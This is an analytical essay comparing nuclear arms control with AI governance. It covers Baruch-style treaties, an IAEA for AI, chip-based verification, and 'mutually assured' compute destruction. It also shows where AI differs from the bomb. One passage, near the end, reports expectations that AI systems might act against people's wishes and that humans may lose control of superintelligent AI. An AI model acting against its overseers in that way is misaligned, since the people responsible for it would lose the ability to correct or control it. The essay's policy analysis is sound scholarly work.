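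Nuclear history also includes warnings about weapons that did not yet exist, and these warnings are closer to many of today's warnings about AI. Before the war, Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep their work on fission secret. Hatz reports that a 2015 study by Grace found he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Spies later got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord argues from this that an AI developer should not put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because its ideas would leak and its rivals would be close behind.

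Telling governments that time is short can also encourage them to use force. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that in the late 1940s, General Arnold, other American commanders and several prominent writers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

### Treaties modelled on the nuclear ones

Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants a treaty that would succeed where the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed. The coalition has written a 356-page memo and is privately lobbying people who might influence President Trump, including Vice President JD Vance and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Individuals did matter in 1946, when Baruch rewrote the American plan partly out of vanity. But winning over one president would not remove the other obstacles that Zaidi and Dafoe describe.

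A blog essay, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate, but concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals.

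*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a treaty to stop advanced AI from spreading, verified limits on developing and using it, and an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern because governments could still test underground. Governments may therefore accept a limit on one kind of AI more readily if another kind gives them most of what they want.

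### An atomic energy agency for AI

Many proposals for governing AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have cited the agency as an example.

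*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that people who make such proposals often confuse two kinds of checking. The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants, while rival governments check each other's weapons under arms control treaties. An agency for AI might check what a company's computers were doing, but a limit agreed between the United States and China would also need the kind of checking used in arms control.

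Most schemes for checking AI rely on hardware. Training an advanced system takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so controlling them looks a little like controlling uranium. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Hatz adds that anyone who obtains a finished system's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can skip the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium.

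In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control. Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, is more hopeful, arguing that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

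Better verification methods might not be enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. Closer monitoring would give more assurance but reveal more secrets. Better AI tools for analysing the records would help inspectors catch cheating, but also work out things they were not supposed to learn. Opponents at home could use any remaining doubt to demand still more monitoring. Panda likewise considers the main obstacles to nuclear verification political, and expects the same for AI.

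### Upkeep and deterrence

If the nuclear risk has continued all along, no treaty or safe decade would end the risk from AI either, and later governments would have to keep renewing their protections against it. Limits on AI might need more upkeep than limits on warheads, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable systems every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

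The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative to get governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before present choices constrain later ones. But the expiry of New START suggests that good early choices may not bind later governments.

Upkeep matters more the longer an arrangement has to last. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. All AI research becomes public so countries can see what others are doing. If such a deal had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting those eleven years (0.95^11) but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century.

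A temporary deal on AI is a much more realistic aim than a permanent one, provided that researchers use the time to learn how to control superintelligence. Limits on nuclear weapons can't end this way, because no research could make the weapons harmless. AI may also need permanent limits if each new generation of systems brings new dangers.

Other proposals rely on deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower can destroy the other even after being attacked. Hatz describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country might decide not to seek world domination through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to attack the computers it needed. Larsen and colleagues call a similar idea in *AI 2040* "mutually assured compute destruction".

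A threat to destroy a rival's data centres is in one way more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, since a government would be more willing to destroy data centres than to kill millions of people. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a government trying to stop a rival's AI research would have to strike first, after judging from incomplete intelligence that the research had gone too far. A mistaken judgement could start a war, as a false missile warning could have in 1983. If nuclear powers carried out the strikes, the conflict might escalate to nuclear war.

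### Where AI differs from the bomb

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead AI development. A treaty on AI would therefore have to bind companies that did not sign it. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies to an American president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, because each can make a decision that might eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, but notes that the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a system a company has released.

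In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Public release weakens both deterrence and upkeep. A government can count a rival's warheads and sometimes persuade it to dismantle them, but it cannot recall a system that thousands of people have downloaded, or easily tell which of those people to punish.

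AI Frontiers considers the nuclear comparison conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Bombs have hardly any use except destruction and the threat of it, so a country that gives them up loses little else. Strict limits on AI, however, could delay new medicines and other benefits. Because that loss might be large, it matters more with AI than it did with the test ban whether the experts have exaggerated the danger.

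AI systems might themselves act against people's wishes, and this is the difference from nuclear technology with the least precedent. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with AI to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI, unlike bombs and reactors, is a complex adaptive system. Larsen and colleagues do not expect people to keep control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues. Deterrence and the nuclear taboo restrained leaders who feared for their countries and their reputations. There is no reason to assume that either would restrain an AI system, though both might still restrain the governments that build AI.

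### The case for keeping the comparison

Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than electrification or the Industrial Revolution. He says the two technologies pose similar systemic risks, need similar coordination, and share early years of brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions. Speculation and inadequate institutions also accompanied the early railways, so his case depends mainly on the scale of the risk, which is disputed.

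Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI is much like a bomb. She says this history gives them precise ideas about deterrence and stability, shows them which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Daley similarly calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic".

Counting both similarities and differences as lessons answers critics who think a list of differences is enough to make the comparison useless. But it also means that no evidence could show the comparison had failed, so each lesson needs support from evidence about AI. For example, the history of the Baruch Plan can suggest that a rival will refuse to be inspected first, but only evidence about present governments can show whether China or the United States would refuse.

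In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. The events of 1946 give some reason to doubt that order. Congress was debating who should run America's domestic atomic programme, and the atomic scientists spent much of their time on that fight. Zaidi and Dafoe think the domestic debate also made international control more partisan, and that the divisions might have been milder if that debate had come afterwards.
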